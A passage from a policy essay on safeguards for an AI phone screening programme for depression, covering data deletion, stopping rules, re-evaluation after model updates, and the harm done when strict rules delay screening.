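A deletion date limits how long a flag can harm someone and keeps later models from searching old calls. The operator could delete the recording once a clinician has reviewed it, and delete the flag itself if the clinician finds no illness.

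Once a flag enters a person's medical record, rules on keeping such records may override the deletion date, so only confirmed diagnoses should go there. Researchers need old results to learn whether the programme worked, and a separate body could keep a copy without names for that purpose alone. A transcript of someone describing their life may still identify them, so scores and outcomes would be safer to keep than transcripts.

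Stopping rules help prevent a programme from continuing only because nobody wants to admit it has failed. Before launch, the organisers could agree to stop if the trial rules out a worthwhile benefit, if suicidal thoughts become more common among people who receive a result, or if the PPV falls below a set level. An outside committee should decide whether to stop, as often happens in drug trials. Funding could also end automatically after three years unless that committee renews it.

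The operator will probably change the model during that time and may argue that bad results apply only to the old version. Zuckerman told the FDA's meeting that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate. The rules should therefore apply to the programme rather than to one version of its software, and they should require a new accuracy check after each major update.

### People whom strict rules leave undetected

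Every safeguard that delays screening also harms people, and they are harder to notice than people who are wrongly flagged. By the earlier estimates, the phone programme would correctly flag about 20,000 depressed people whom no doctor had identified, and about 1,000 of them would recover as a result. If those estimates are right, a two-year delay would leave 2,000 people ill who could have recovered. The strictest rules could also leave screening to companies that call their products wellness tools and don't test them.

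Business groups add that slow or unclear rules keep good products off the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Kintsugi told the FDA that the agency's process often takes start-ups several years and costs them millions of dollars. Chang's closing letter blames the company's failure on timing, luck and a distressed market, not the FDA, so the failure is only weak evidence for this complaint.

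Regulators could compromise by accepting less evidence before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and Covington reports that the FDA has asked for views on this. Abrams opposes the idea because he thinks the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. The compromise is more defensible for a programme that starts as a randomised trial, since half the flagged people get any benefit immediately and the comparison group shows whether there is one. It is much less defensible if monitoring means waiting for complaints, since participants in DISCOVER rarely complained.

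The objection also applies much more to some safeguards than to others. Requiring a trial and limiting the number of calls do leave people unscreened for a time, though flagging someone does little if no clinician can see them. Keeping results from employers and the police doesn't delay any calls, and it would probably help the agent find more people, because those who feel safe from consequences at work or with the police have less reason to hide their distress as the Chinese medical students did.
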